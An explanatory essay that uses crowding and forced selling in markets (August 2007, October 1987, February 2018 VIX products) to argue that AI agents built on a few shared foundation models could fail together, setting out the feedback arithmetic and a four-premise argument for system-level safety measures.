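# What crowding in quantitative trading teaches about correlated failures of AI agents

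## Markets, AI agents and the argument from one to the other

Quantitative trading means buying and selling securities by rules that computers derive from data. Firms that trade this way study much the same data and often arrive at much the same holdings. Traders call this crowding when many investors hold such similar positions that they would all need to close them at once. Crowding does no visible harm on most days, but in August 2007 a number of quantitative funds lost large sums within a week, apparently after the hurried sale of one or more big portfolios, and in the flash crash of May 2010 US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within the hour.

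AI agents are AI systems that take actions rather than only answer questions. Businesses use them for research, sales, customer support and much else. They are newer than the funds but have a similar feature, since most of the well-known ones run on models from a few companies. Several groups of economists, lawyers and computer scientists argue that agents could fail together, much as the funds did. Their argument draws a good deal on finance, so the market side comes first.

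### How an order moves a price

An order is an instruction to buy or sell. Someone has to take the other side, and often that is a market maker. *Market Maker* (2000), an information page from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), defines a market maker as a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a particular stock regularly and at publicly quoted prices. The firm quotes a price at which it will buy (the bid) and a slightly higher one at which it will sell (the ask), and aims to earn the difference.

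Suppose three market makers each bid for 100 shares of the same stock, at $50.00, $49.95 and $49.85. A fund that sells 300 shares at once fills all three bids and receives about $49.93 a share. The next seller finds only lower bids, say $49.80. Nothing has changed at the company, and the order alone lowered the price by 20 cents. The price change that an order itself causes is called price impact. Liquidity is how much one can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. Had each market maker bid for 10,000 shares, the fund could have sold its 300 at $50.00 without moving the price.

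Buying and selling offset each other, so what counts is the imbalance between them. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulate a market of AI traders with a very simple rule for this:

new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders

The number δ is small in a liquid market and large in a thin one. If δ is $2 and 100 traders each trade one share, the price rises by 20 cents when 55 buy and 45 sell. When all 100 sell, it falls by $2, even though each trader's order is no larger than before.

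Price impact in real markets doesn't follow this straight line. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) examined nearly eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records that let them follow each trader's orders. They found that average impact grows with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. In their formula, the impact as a share of the stock's normal daily price movement is about 0.84 times the square root of the order's share of daily trading volume. For a stock that normally moves 2 percent a day, an order worth 1 percent of the day's volume would shift the price by roughly 0.17 percent.

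The law describes one trader's orders, so it gives a large fund planning its exit less reassurance than it seems to. If it also held for the combined orders of ten equal funds selling together, the price would fall a little over three times as far as each fund had allowed for, and the whole fall would apply to whatever each still had to sell.

The supply of bids isn't fixed either. Khandani and Lo (2007) point out in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* that a market maker who keeps buying during a long run of sales loses money on nearly everything bought. They add that some hedge funds do a similar job when they buy yesterday's losing stocks and sell yesterday's winners, absorbing other people's imbalances for a profit. Part of a market's liquidity therefore depends on other traders being willing to keep trading.

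### Borrowed money and forced sales

Long/short funds matter most here. A long/short fund owns some stocks (its long positions) and sells others short, meaning it borrows shares, sells them and must buy them back later. It gains when the stocks it owns rise and when the stocks it shorted fall. If it holds equal amounts on the two sides, the fund is roughly "market-neutral". When the whole market drops 5 percent, the loss on its long positions and the gain on its short positions largely cancel, so its return depends mainly on how the stocks it owns perform relative to those it shorted.

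That difference is usually small, so funds enlarge it by borrowing. A fund's leverage is its total positions divided by its own capital. Khandani and Lo give the example of a fund with $100 million of long positions, $100 million of short positions and $25 million of capital, which has a leverage of 8. A $2 million profit is then an 8 percent return, compared with 2 percent on $100 million of capital.

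In the opposite case, the stocks the fund owns fall by 1 percent and those it shorted rise by 1 percent. The fund has lost $2 million and has $23 million left, but its positions still add up to $200 million, so its leverage has risen to 8.7 without any trading. To get back to 8, it must close $16 million of positions, eight times what it lost. It does this by selling stocks it owns and buying back stocks it shorted, which pushes prices further against the positions it keeps and against every other fund that has the same ones.

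A fund may choose to do this, or its lender may force it to. A margin call is a lender's demand for more cash or securities after the assets behind a loan have lost value. In an example from the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on the subject, an investor buys $16,000 of stock, half of it with money borrowed from a broker. The stock falls to $12,000, which leaves the investor $4,000 after the debt. That is enough if the broker requires 25 percent of the stock's value ($3,000), but a broker that requires 40 percent ($4,800) can demand another $800. An investor with no cash would have to sell $2,000 of stock, rather than $800, to meet the 40 percent requirement, because the holding must shrink to $10,000 before $4,000 is 40 percent of it.

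The broker may also raise its requirement without advance notice, choose which securities to sell and sell them without asking. Hedge funds negotiate their own terms with their lenders, but the principle is the same. Selling positions to reduce borrowing is called deleveraging. Because a fall in price triggers it, a lower price leads to more selling instead of attracting buyers as it ordinarily would.

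### Foundation models, providers and agents

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The best-known families today are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as a base for what others build. They also noted that every product built on the model inherits its defects.

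A provider is the company that trains a foundation model and supplies access to it. Often another firm between the provider and the user adapts the model to a particular job. In the legal study *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) stress how little each party in this chain knows. The provider knows the model's weaknesses but not how it is used, and the user may never hear of those weaknesses.

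An AI agent is a system that takes actions and is built on a foundation model. Definitions vary, but perhaps the most practical is the one *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used to decide which products to list. An agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, change things in the world through software tools, and handle loosely worded instructions across a range of tasks. Reed and colleagues write that the user sets the goal and the agent decides how to reach it.

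Thirty widely used products met the test at the end of 2025, and nearly all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Nine let the customer choose among providers. In others, the customer doesn't see the choice. For example, a business that sets up an agent in Breeze, a product of the software company HubSpot, gets whichever OpenAI model the software selects.

### Three ways of failing together

When many agents go wrong on the same day, at least three different things may have happened.

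Agents may fail together because a component they share has broken. For example, fifty companies might use agents to pay their invoices, with every agent running on the same provider's model. If an overnight update made the model read 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April, all fifty companies would pay those bills a month early the next morning. The agents have no contact with one another, and repairing the model repairs them all. Staufer and colleagues list service outages, price changes and lapses in safety as failures that could spread from a provider in this way.

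Agents can also fail together when nothing has broken, because they respond alike to the same input. For example, five hundred cafés might use purchasing agents from several providers when a news site wrongly reports that a major coffee port is about to close. Each agent orders three months' supply, as a prudent buyer would, and by evening the wholesaler has no coffee. Reed and colleagues expect something like this where firms use agents with similar models and overlapping training data. Such agents may settle on the same strategy without any agreement between them.

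The remaining possibility is that one agent's action worsened conditions for the next. Suppose a booking site is running slowly. One agent gets no reply and repeats its request every second, which slows the site a little more. A second agent, which would have got its answer in time, now gets none and starts repeating its request too. These agents could come from rival providers and share only the site. A shared environment is a market, network or service through which one agent's action changes the conditions others face. The deleveraging fund is another example, since its sales lower the prices at which other funds with the same assets must value their holdings.

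The three can look identical from outside, but a fix for one may do nothing for another. A backup provider would have helped the fifty companies but not the cafés, which already had several providers.

These kinds of failure can also combine. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional disaster that starts with a minor bug at a large internet company (a broken component). Many firms' agents all react by renting servers elsewhere at the same time (a similar response). Agents at the other cloud companies mistake the rush for a cyberattack and shut customers out. Customers with their own servers switch to them, and the extra demand for electricity leads agents at the power utilities to impose blackouts. The story doesn't show how likely such a disaster is, but each step is easy to follow.

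*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a mathematical paper by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, models agents that may defer to what other agents do. If they defer more when conditions are bad, the whole population begins to move together even without a common shock. Interaction then produces the similarity between agents, whereas one would expect the similarity to come first.

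### The argument in four premises

Put together from these works, the argument from markets to AI agents runs as follows.

Premise 1: AI agents built on a few foundation models tend to behave alike, and to make the same mistakes.

Premise 2: These agents act in environments that link them, so that what one does affects the others.

Premise 3: Their common response can exceed what the environment is able to absorb, and can then feed on itself.

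Premise 4: Tests of single agents do not reveal this.

Conclusion: Safety requires measurements and controls at the level of the whole system, in addition to those for each agent.

The first premise extends the observation about inherited defects. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) contains an early version: if an entire field built nearly all its systems on one or a few foundation models, the quirks of those models could cause failures on an unprecedented scale. Monoculture is the usual word for many users relying on the same model or component. But the premise is about behaviour, and agents that share a model may still behave differently because their instructions, their tools and the data they see also differ. The premise fails if those differences outweigh the common origin.

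For the second premise, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, mention agents that already trade million-dollar assets and expect others in energy management and transport. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) describes a case in which millions of people take investment advice from agents built on the same few models, and the market connects them all. But many agents summarise documents or tidy spreadsheets and hardly interact, so how widely the premise holds depends on what people use agents for.

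The third premise contains two claims. The first is that whatever the agents have in common does not average out, however many there are, and Ross and colleagues make this the centre of their theory. Under the simple price rule from earlier, if 100 traders each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, the imbalance is typically about 10 shares and the price moves by about 20 cents. With 10,000 traders it moves by only about 2 cents, because independent choices cancel out better in a larger crowd. If all the traders sell, the price falls by $2 whether there are 100 or 10,000. The second claim is that this fall will itself cause more selling. Neither claim means that similarity is always harmful. If the stock really is worth $2 less, the agents' agreement has brought the price to the right level.

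On the fourth premise, Hammond and colleagues write that today's AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation" although they will soon interact. A café's purchasing agent would pass any reasonable test in isolation, since ordering extra coffee before a shortage is a good decision for one café. Agents do not always get even this testing. Staufer and colleagues found safety documents about the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for only four of the thirty products they studied.

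The market comparison does not account for all of this by itself. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, the agents behave alike because they share a model, whereas the funds of 2007 had overlapping holdings. The agents also act for ordinary savers rather than leveraged institutions. Savers who haven't borrowed don't get margin calls, so whatever keeps their agents selling must be something other than a lender.

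Those who accept the four premises draw somewhat different versions of the conclusion. Hammond and colleagues ask first for tests of many agents together and studies of how well those tests match real use. Reed and colleagues report that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests, to be in place by the end of 2026. Nagaraj and Lee go furthest, with a model in which monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared foundation model, and only steps taken beforehand, such as limiting how many agents depend on any one foundation model, reduce it. They describe their numbers as illustrative and leave fitting their model to real deployments as an open problem.

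## Crowding: the losses of August 2007

### When a position is crowded

The quantitative funds that lost money in August 2007 kept their holdings secret, yet they seem to have owned much the same stocks. Traders would call those stocks crowded. A position is crowded if many investors hold it, if their combined holding is large compared with what the market can absorb in the time they would have to exit, and if one event could make them all exit at once.

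Suppose ten funds each hold $50 million of a stock, and $100 million of that stock trades on a normal day. A fund that limits its sales to a tenth of daily trading can sell its holding in five days, and it will plan on five days if it knows only its own holdings. If all ten funds sell at the same time and limit their combined sales to a tenth of daily trading, they will need fifty days.

Khandani and Lo use the word a little differently, for a strategy with too much capital relative to its return per unit of risk. The problem in August 2007 was the difficulty of leaving, but a strategy that is crowded in their sense can still be easy to leave, for instance if its investors are patient and have no debts.

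Funds can crowd into the same holdings without copying one another, as Pedersen (2009) argues in *When Everyone Runs for the Exit*. In the textbook theory of investment, people who separately analyse the same data all choose the same portfolio, the one with the highest expected return for its risk. Real traders' portfolios differ more than that, but those of the most skilled traders in any market are likely to overlap.

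It does not require collusion either. Khandani and Lo describe the funds' cuts that week as "unintentionally coordinated". An agreement might even have helped, since funds that had all promised to borrow less would have had less to sell. Khandani and Lo doubt such an agreement could last, because each fund would earn more by breaking it.

Leverage separates a crowded position from one that is merely popular. Millions of savers own the same large companies through index funds. They may panic and sell together, but no lender can force them to, and most can wait for years. A fund with positions worth eight times its capital may not be able to wait, because its lenders can force it to sell.

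### The week of 6 August

Trouble in American subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) had been spreading for months. Two Bear Stearns credit funds collapsed in June, and Sowood Capital Management lost more than half its money in July. In the week of Monday 6 August, the losses reached funds that invested mainly in listed shares. Nearly all the affected funds were quantitative, and many were market-neutral, so a general fall in share prices should have done them little harm.

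Khandani and Lo collected press reports of the losses. One fund at Renaissance Technologies, which had among the best records in the industry, had lost 8.7 percent so far that month. A Highbridge fund had lost 18 percent by August 8, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how far returns typically stray from their average, and if returns followed the usual bell curve, a move of 25 standard deviations should never happen.

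### A reconstruction without the records

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' holdings, trades or loan agreements, so they used public share prices to calculate what a simple strategy of the same general type would have earned each day. They then looked for abnormal losses.

Their strategy is "contrarian": like some hedge funds, it buys yesterday's losing stocks and shorts yesterday's winners, in proportion to how far each one strayed from the average:

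position in a stock today = −(its return yesterday − the average return yesterday) / number of stocks

If the average stock rose 1 percent yesterday, a stock that rose 3 percent gets a short position, and a stock that fell 1 percent gets a long position of the same size. The long and short positions are always equal in total size, which keeps the portfolio roughly market-neutral. Khandani and Lo applied the rule to about 3,700 US stocks.

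The strategy earns money when yesterday's price moves partly reverse, as they often do once the price impact of large orders fades, and loses money when the moves continue. A fund that takes several days to sell a large portfolio pushes the same prices in the same direction each day, so an unusual loss for the contrarian strategy suggests that a fund may be selling a large portfolio.

The basic calculation assumes a leverage of 2. At a leverage of 8, every gain or loss is four times as large. The table compares both with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

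| Day | S&P 500 | Simulated strategy, leverage 2 | Simulated strategy, leverage 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 August | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Sum for the week | +1.57% | −0.43% | −1.72% |

On Tuesday and Wednesday the strategy lost heavily while the S&P 500 rose. Its three-day loss of 6.85 percent, at a leverage of 2, was 7.6 times the three-day standard deviation implied by its 2006 returns. Friday's gain reversed most of the loss, so the total for the week was not unusual.

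The leverage of 8 is an inference. Khandani and Lo found that the strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57 percent in 1998 to 0.15 percent in 2006, and calculated that a fund would have needed a leverage of nearly 8 to match its 1998 return. They later put the common range at 4 to 10. The three-day loss is about 14 percent at a leverage of 4 and about 34 percent at 10. The assumed leverage changes how severe the week's losses look, but not which days were good or bad.

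They also ran the simulation through August and September 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the bond fund Long-Term Capital Management needed a rescue. The strategy's largest daily loss in those two months was 1.62 percent, and it gained 6.59 percent the next day. So a financial crisis alone doesn't produce the pattern of August 2007. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007 more firms ran both bond and share strategies, more money followed the share strategies, and the funds had borrowed more.

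### July, and two mornings in August

Khandani and Lo published a second paper in 2011, using the prices of individual trades. It added two simulations to the first.

One used five factors, measurable characteristics that investors believe predict a stock's return. Three were value factors, which measure how cheap a share is relative to the company's book value (roughly, its assets minus its debts), earnings or cash flow. The other two were momentum factors, which measure recent growth in the share price or in earnings. At the end of each month, Khandani and Lo sorted the companies of the S&P 1500, a broader index, into ten groups by each factor and calculated the return from buying the top group and shorting the bottom one.

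The value portfolios fell steadily through July, while the momentum portfolios rose. That proves little by itself, because factors drift for many reasons. Trading volume provides further evidence. If funds were closing factor portfolios, trading should have been heaviest in the stocks at the top and bottom of the rankings, since those are the ones such funds own or have shorted. The share of the daily variation in trading between stocks that the rankings could explain climbed in late July and passed 10 percent in early August. It stayed above 5 percent from September to November, a level it had not reached before July, so some funds were apparently still selling months after the August losses.

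The other simulation was of a simple market maker. Every five minutes it bought the tenth of stocks that had just fallen most, shorted the tenth that had just risen most, and closed both positions five minutes later. In the first three days of August it earned between 0.04 and 0.07 percent per round. It lost about 0.01 percent per round on the 6th and the 7th, 0.19 percent on the 8th and 0.10 percent on the 9th. Holding positions longer usually helped, but on the 8th a position held for an hour lost 0.62 percent because prices kept moving in the same direction instead of reversing.

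These tools let Khandani and Lo date the selling to the minute. They found a short burst on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., when two of the value portfolios suddenly dropped. A larger burst, strongest among financial companies, lasted from the market's opening on Monday 6 August until about 1 p.m. The daily figures in the table show only small gains for that Monday.

Shares of Radian Group, a mortgage insurer, opened that Monday at $23.27, fell as low as $17.44 and closed at $23.23, so the closing price gave almost no sign of the fall. The simulated market maker lost money on Radian in 35 of the day's 76 rounds, when chance alone would have produced about eight. The news that summer was bad for mortgage insurers, but it doesn't easily explain why the shares recovered by the close.

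### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis is that somebody quickly closed ("unwound") one or more large market-neutral portfolios. In their account, the resulting price changes caused losses at every fund with a similar portfolio, and the funds with the greatest overlap lost most. After Wednesday many of these funds cut their own positions, either by choice or because they had broken their lenders' limits, and these cuts caused Thursday's losses. Funds that own shares without shorting any probably sold too, which would help to explain why the S&P 500 also fell that day. By Friday the selling had ended, or new buyers had noticed the low prices, and prices recovered.

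Khandani and Lo suspect that the first seller was a fund or a bank's trading desk that ran several strategies, had lost money on mortgages and sold whatever was easiest to sell. The timing fits, because firms need several business days after the end of a month to value their portfolios and would have been confronting July's losses at about that time. But they also describe a version in which the first sales weren't forced, and a few managers prudently decided to borrow less, unaware of how many others held the same positions. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

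They warn repeatedly that their evidence is indirect. They write that they "may be far off the mark", and that one crude strategy is a poor stand-in for the variety of real funds. In the first paper they assumed that people in the industry knew what had happened, but by the second they doubted that even the participants had seen everything. The funds and their prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds and handle their trades, hold the evidence that would settle the matter, a record of who sold what and at whose demand.

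Pedersen's account is closer to an insider's view, since he has been affiliated with AQR Capital Management, a quantitative investment firm. He cites estimates that quantitative funds held $300–400 billion each of long and short positions in shares by mid-2007, and says some prime brokers believed the funds cut these positions roughly in half during the event. The figures are informed, but they come from unnamed sources in the industry.

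### Other explanations

The obvious alternative explanation is bad news about the companies themselves, which accounts for the July losses fairly well. Pedersen points out that cheap companies had attracted buyers who finance takeovers with debt, and that investors sold these shares when such debt became hard to get. Cheap companies also tended to owe more, so higher borrowing costs hurt them more. Value portfolios might have fallen in July even if no fund had rushed to sell.

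The week of 6 August is harder to explain by news. News that makes a company worth less should lower its price for good, but most of that week's price moves reversed within days. Pedersen also followed a value and momentum strategy minute by minute. It lost money in 90 percent of the ten-minute intervals on the Tuesday and gained in 75 percent of them on the Friday. Since nobody knows the next piece of news in advance, prices that respond to news should rise about as often as they fall. Losses as steady as Tuesday's look more like the effect of someone executing a very large order in pieces.

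The losses also varied with company size, roughly as the unwind hypothesis implies. Large quantitative funds avoid the smallest companies, whose shares they can't trade in large amounts, and find little profit in the biggest. Khandani and Lo ran the contrarian strategy separately on ten size groups. From Tuesday to Thursday, it gained about 2.5 percent among the smallest companies, but lost about 3.5 percent among the largest and 9.3 percent in the fourth-smallest group. The fit is loose, since the seventh group lost only 5 percent and the eighth nearly 9. Still, a strategy that had simply stopped working would be unlikely to make money in the one group that large funds avoid.

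Khandani and Lo use a thought experiment to show that the funds could have lost money even if their models had not failed. In it, many large funds buy the US stocks with odd identification numbers and short those with even numbers, a rule with no merit. If one of these funds sells quickly, all the others lose money, and how much they lose depends on the size and speed of the sale. The same would happen if the funds shared an excellent rule. The losses are therefore weak evidence of how well the funds picked stocks, and Friday's recovery suggests that they were picking about as well as before.

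The risk models failed because they estimated future losses from past price movements, and the past contained no mass exit from these positions. The funds' own trading made this worse. They bought what had fallen and sold what had risen, which smoothed prices in ordinary times and made their strategies look safe enough to justify more borrowing. In a note quoted by Khandani and Lo, a Lehman Brothers analyst concluded that the risk models had not allowed for quantitative managers "becoming our own asset class".

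For the argument about AI agents, August 2007 is good evidence that participants can harm one another through a shared environment. It is weaker evidence that participants built alike make the same mistakes, because the funds' common choice of stocks was not obviously a mistake. They did, however, all misjudge the danger of holding the same stocks as other funds.

In their second paper, Khandani and Lo added a shortage of buyers to the unwind hypothesis. Except for price momentum, the link between factor rankings and trading volume was no stronger on 8 and 9 August than earlier in the week, yet losses were far larger. If selling had not grown much, the larger losses probably came from a drop in buying. Khandani and Lo suspect that the missing buyers were hedge funds that had been acting as market makers. Unlike the market makers appointed by the exchanges, these funds had no duty to keep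 trading, and two days of small losses may have driven them out.

This is the least secure part of the account. Khandani and Lo have no figures for market makers' capital, and heavier selling alone could have caused the losses in their simulation. They also rely on a measure of price impact that jumped on Friday 10 August, two days after the market makers' supposed departure. The same measure had already risen by half between 2 and 26 July, so the market had lost some of its liquidity before the worst week began.

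### Hundreds of positions, one exit

A typical market-neutral portfolio contained several hundred positions, which protects a fund well against problems that affect one company at a time. If one of 500 equal holdings becomes worthless, the fund loses 0.2% of its investment. But when another fund with the same 500 holdings sells them all, every position moves the wrong way on the same day, so owning 500 protects the fund no better than owning five.

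The lists overlapped partly because the funds had found the same patterns in the same historical data. Many also used risk software from the same few suppliers, such as MSCI Barra and Northfield, and so balanced their portfolios in similar ways. No manager could see the overlap from inside one fund. It didn't show in the market indexes either, because the funds were closing positions in thousands of stocks, which pushed some prices up and others down. Funds have since tried to measure crowding directly, with mixed success.

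Investors who had spread their money across several kinds of hedge fund got less protection than they might have expected. Khandani and Lo compared indexes for 13 types of fund before and after the end of 2000. For example, the absolute correlation between multi-strategy funds and funds that invest in developing countries rose from 7 to 52 percent. All 13 types lost money in August 2007, though the market-neutral index fell by only 0.39 percent. Either most of the funds in that index waited out the bad week and recovered, or the index did not include the funds that lost the most.

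### Selling before Friday

Friday's rebound helped only those who still had positions. Suppose a fund starts the week with $100 million of capital and $800 million of positions, and earns the returns of Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy. Leaving aside trading costs and the fund's own price impact, its capital on Friday evening depends on what it did in between:

| What the fund did | Capital on Friday evening |
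|---|---|
| Kept $800 million of positions all week | $98.3 million |
| Reset its leverage to 8 every evening | $94.5 million |
| Halved its positions on Wednesday evening | $92.2 million |
| Halved its positions on Thursday evening | $86.4 million |
| Closed everything on Thursday evening | $74.6 million |

A fund's loss can still shrink if prices recover, but selling makes the loss final. The fund that closed everything on Thursday had been through the same three days as the fund that kept its positions, but it ended the week with $24 million less.

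Each fund had good reason to sell. By Thursday evening, the fund that held on had $74.6 million of capital supporting $800 million of positions, a leverage of nearly 11, and it needed a lender who would tolerate that. No one could know that the rebound would come the next day, and two more days like Thursday would have lost the fund another $23 million. Khandani and Lo call the decision to cut positions "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous", since each fund protected itself but caused losses for the others.

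Investors with money to spare did very well. In Khandani and Lo's later simulation, a contrarian portfolio that bought at Wednesday's closing prices and held for five trading days gained 8.2 percent at a leverage of only 2.

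## Selling rules that deepen the fall they respond to

The quantitative funds of August 2007 hurt one another because they held similar stocks. Investors with different holdings and opinions can also hurt one another if they follow similar rules about when to sell. Most such rules are meant to limit losses, and they can work well as long as few investors follow them.

### From one sale to the next

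Suppose several funds, each with a leverage of 5, together own $50 billion of shares on $10 billion of capital, and bad news lowers the share prices by 1 percent. The funds lose $0.5 billion. Their remaining $9.5 billion supports $47.5 billion of shares at that leverage, but they own $49.5 billion. To keep their leverage constant, they must sell $2 billion, which is 4 percent of what they held before the fall.

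The same steps work for any leverage L. If assets worth A fall by a fraction x, the loss is xA. Capital drops from A/L to A/L − xA, so the funds can keep assets worth A − LxA. They have A − xA, and they sell the difference:

sale = (L − 1) × x × A

(The long/short fund described earlier, with a leverage of 8, had to close eight times its loss rather than seven, because a short position grows as it loses money.)

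Now suppose that every $5 billion of selling lowers the price by 1 percent. The $2 billion sale then causes a further fall of 0.4 percent, which makes the funds sell another $0.8 billion, which lowers the price by another 0.16 percent, and so on:

1% + 0.4% + 0.16% + 0.064% + … = 1% / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67%

The 0.4 is the feedback strength, g, meaning the further price fall produced by the selling that a fall of one unit triggers. In general:

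g = (L − 1) × common holdings × price impact per dollar sold

total fall = first fall / (1 − g)

The second formula holds only while g is below 1. At g = 1, each round of selling lowers the price as much as the round before, and the sum has no bound.

| Leverage | Common holdings | g | Total fall after a 1% shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $50 billion | 0.2 | 1.25% |
| 5 | $50 billion | 0.4 | 1.67% |
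| 8 | $50 billion | 0.7 | 3.33% |
| 5 | $100 billion | 0.8 | 5% |
| 5 | $112.5 billion | 0.9 | 10% |
| 5 | $125 billion | 1 | No bound |

At a leverage of 5, doubling the common holdings from $50 billion to $100 billion triples the total fall. A fund that knows only its own holdings can't calculate g, so it can't tell which row of the table applies. Even a manager who thinks the shares have become cheap has to sell them to keep leverage at 5.

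The fall is unbounded only in the model. At a leverage of 5, a 20 percent fall wipes out the funds' capital, so the process would stop there at the latest. The model also assumes that price impact is linear, with the tenth billion sold moving the price as much as the first, and that the lower price attracts no outside buyers.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that impact is linear. If impact instead grows with the square root of the total amount sold, as Sato and Kanazawa found for individual traders, and $5 billion still moves the price by 1 percent, then with $125 billion of common holdings the 1 percent shock ends as a fall of about 2.6 percent rather than growing without limit. With $50 billion, the fall is 1.86 percent, slightly worse than under linear impact, because small sales now move the price more. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, which applies the same feedback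 formula to the automated risk rules of AI wealth-management agents, also concludes that such cascades limit themselves. It adds that a given sale moves prices further when markets are volatile, so g rises in a crisis.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 31 percent between the close on Tuesday 13 October 1987 and the close on Monday 19 October. It fell 22.6 percent on that Monday alone, compared with 12.8 percent on the worst day of the 1929 crash. President Reagan appointed an inquiry, usually called the Brady Commission, whose report attributed much of the fall's speed to a technique called portfolio insurance (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988).

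Portfolio insurance was a rule for moving money between shares and cash. Despite the name, no insurer promised to pay for losses. The firms that sold it used computer models to calculate how much of a client's portfolio should be in shares at each level of the market, with less in shares when the market was lower. Under a typical model, a client would sell more than 20 percent of the portfolio after the market fell 10 percent. That is twice the fall, so a pension fund with no debt would sell as heavily as a fund that kept its leverage at 3.

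Most of these firms sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, instead of their clients' shares, because futures were quicker and cheaper to trade. Clients could therefore own quite different shares while their firms sold the same contract. Traders called index arbitrageurs made money from price gaps between the futures and share markets. When futures became unusually cheap, they bought futures and sold shares, which carried the fall from the futures exchange in Chicago to the stock exchange in New York.

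The Brady Commission estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion in assets, after more than fourfold growth in 1987. Pension funds that bought this insurance had typically put more money into shares as the market rose, because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

By the evening of Friday 16 October the market had fallen about 10 percent. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client that had followed its adviser's instructions exactly learned over the weekend that it should sell 70 percent of its remaining shares on Monday. Hedge funds and other active traders could see that the insurers were behind on their sales, and some of these traders sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

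On Monday the insurers sold about $4 billion of futures, over 40 percent of futures volume excluding the exchange's own market makers. Three of them also sold nearly $2 billion of shares in New York, and one institution sold almost $1.1 billion of that in 13 waves. Even so, the insurers sold only a fraction of what their models required, which the Brady Commission estimated at $20–30 billion over the whole episode.

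A rough estimate of g shows that the insurers' responsibility depends on how far their own sales lowered the market. Selling 2 percent of $60 billion for each 1 percent drop in the market comes to $1.2 billion, so g was at least 1 if sales of that size lowered the market by at least 1 percent. If the insurers' sales of nearly $6 billion on Monday caused a quarter of that day's fall, each billion lowered the market by almost 1 percent and g was a little above 1. If they caused a tenth of the fall, g was below 0.5. The insurers were also too slow to sell all that the formula required, which weakened the loop that day but left more selling for later.

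### How much the insurers explain

Nobody established how much of the 1987 fall came from portfolio insurers' sales. Grundfest (1988), an SEC commissioner, referred in the reading list *October 19* to the "conflicting analyses" already circulating within a year of the crash.

The market had reasons to fall besides the insurers' selling. On Wednesday 14 October the US government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than investors had expected, and the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds rose above 10 percent, which made shares less attractive by comparison. The same day, members of Congress announced a bill against the tax benefits of debt-financed takeovers, and the shares of takeover candidates collapsed. Share prices had also been very high relative to earnings that summer.

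Other investors also sold heavily. The insurers' sales made up about a seventh of the $41 billion of shares and futures traded on the two exchanges on Monday. Among large institutions in New York, mutual funds sold more shares than the insurers did, partly to repay customers who were withdrawing their money.

Foreign markets fell too. London was down 10 percent by midday on Monday, before New York had opened. This is weaker evidence than it seems that portfolio insurers weren't to blame, because a storm had closed the London market on Friday, so investors there couldn't react to that day's American losses until Monday. Tokyo and London then fell by nearly 15 percent after New York's crash, which the Brady Commission considered a predictable reaction to a fall in the dominant market.

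The best evidence that portfolio insurance deepened the crash is the timing. The bad news came out on Wednesday, five days before the worst of the fall, and the insurers' heaviest sales coincided with several of the sharpest drops. When the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading for about 45 minutes on Tuesday, which shut out most of the insurers, the Dow rose 125 points, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after trading resumed. But the suspension also removed the very low futures prices that had been frightening share investors, so the insurers' absence may not fully explain the rise. An ordinary panic could also have taken five days to build. The evidence supports the view that portfolio insurance made the fall worse, but not any particular estimate of the percentage it caused.

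### Opposite bets, identical orders

In February 2018 a selling rule of this kind affected investors who had made opposite bets on the VIX. This index, calculated from option prices, measures how much the S&P 500 is likely to move over the next month. Investors who expected turbulence could buy exchange-traded products that multiplied the daily return on VIX futures by two or more, while those who expected calm could buy "inverse" products that paid the opposite of the daily return.

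Each product had to restore its intended exposure every day. Suppose a product that doubles the daily return of VIX futures has $200 million of assets and therefore holds $400 million of futures. If the futures rise by 10 percent, the product gains $40 million, which brings its assets to $240 million and its futures to $440 million. It now needs $480 million of futures, so it buys $40 million more.

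An inverse product with $200 million of assets has sold $200 million of futures short. The same rise costs it $20 million, which leaves it with assets of $180 million, while its short position has grown to $220 million. It has to buy back $40 million. The two products disagree about the future and place the same order. For any product that multiplies the daily return by m, the order is

purchase = m × (m − 1) × x × A

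where x is the rise in the futures and A the product's assets. The result is 2xA both for m = 2 and for m = −1.

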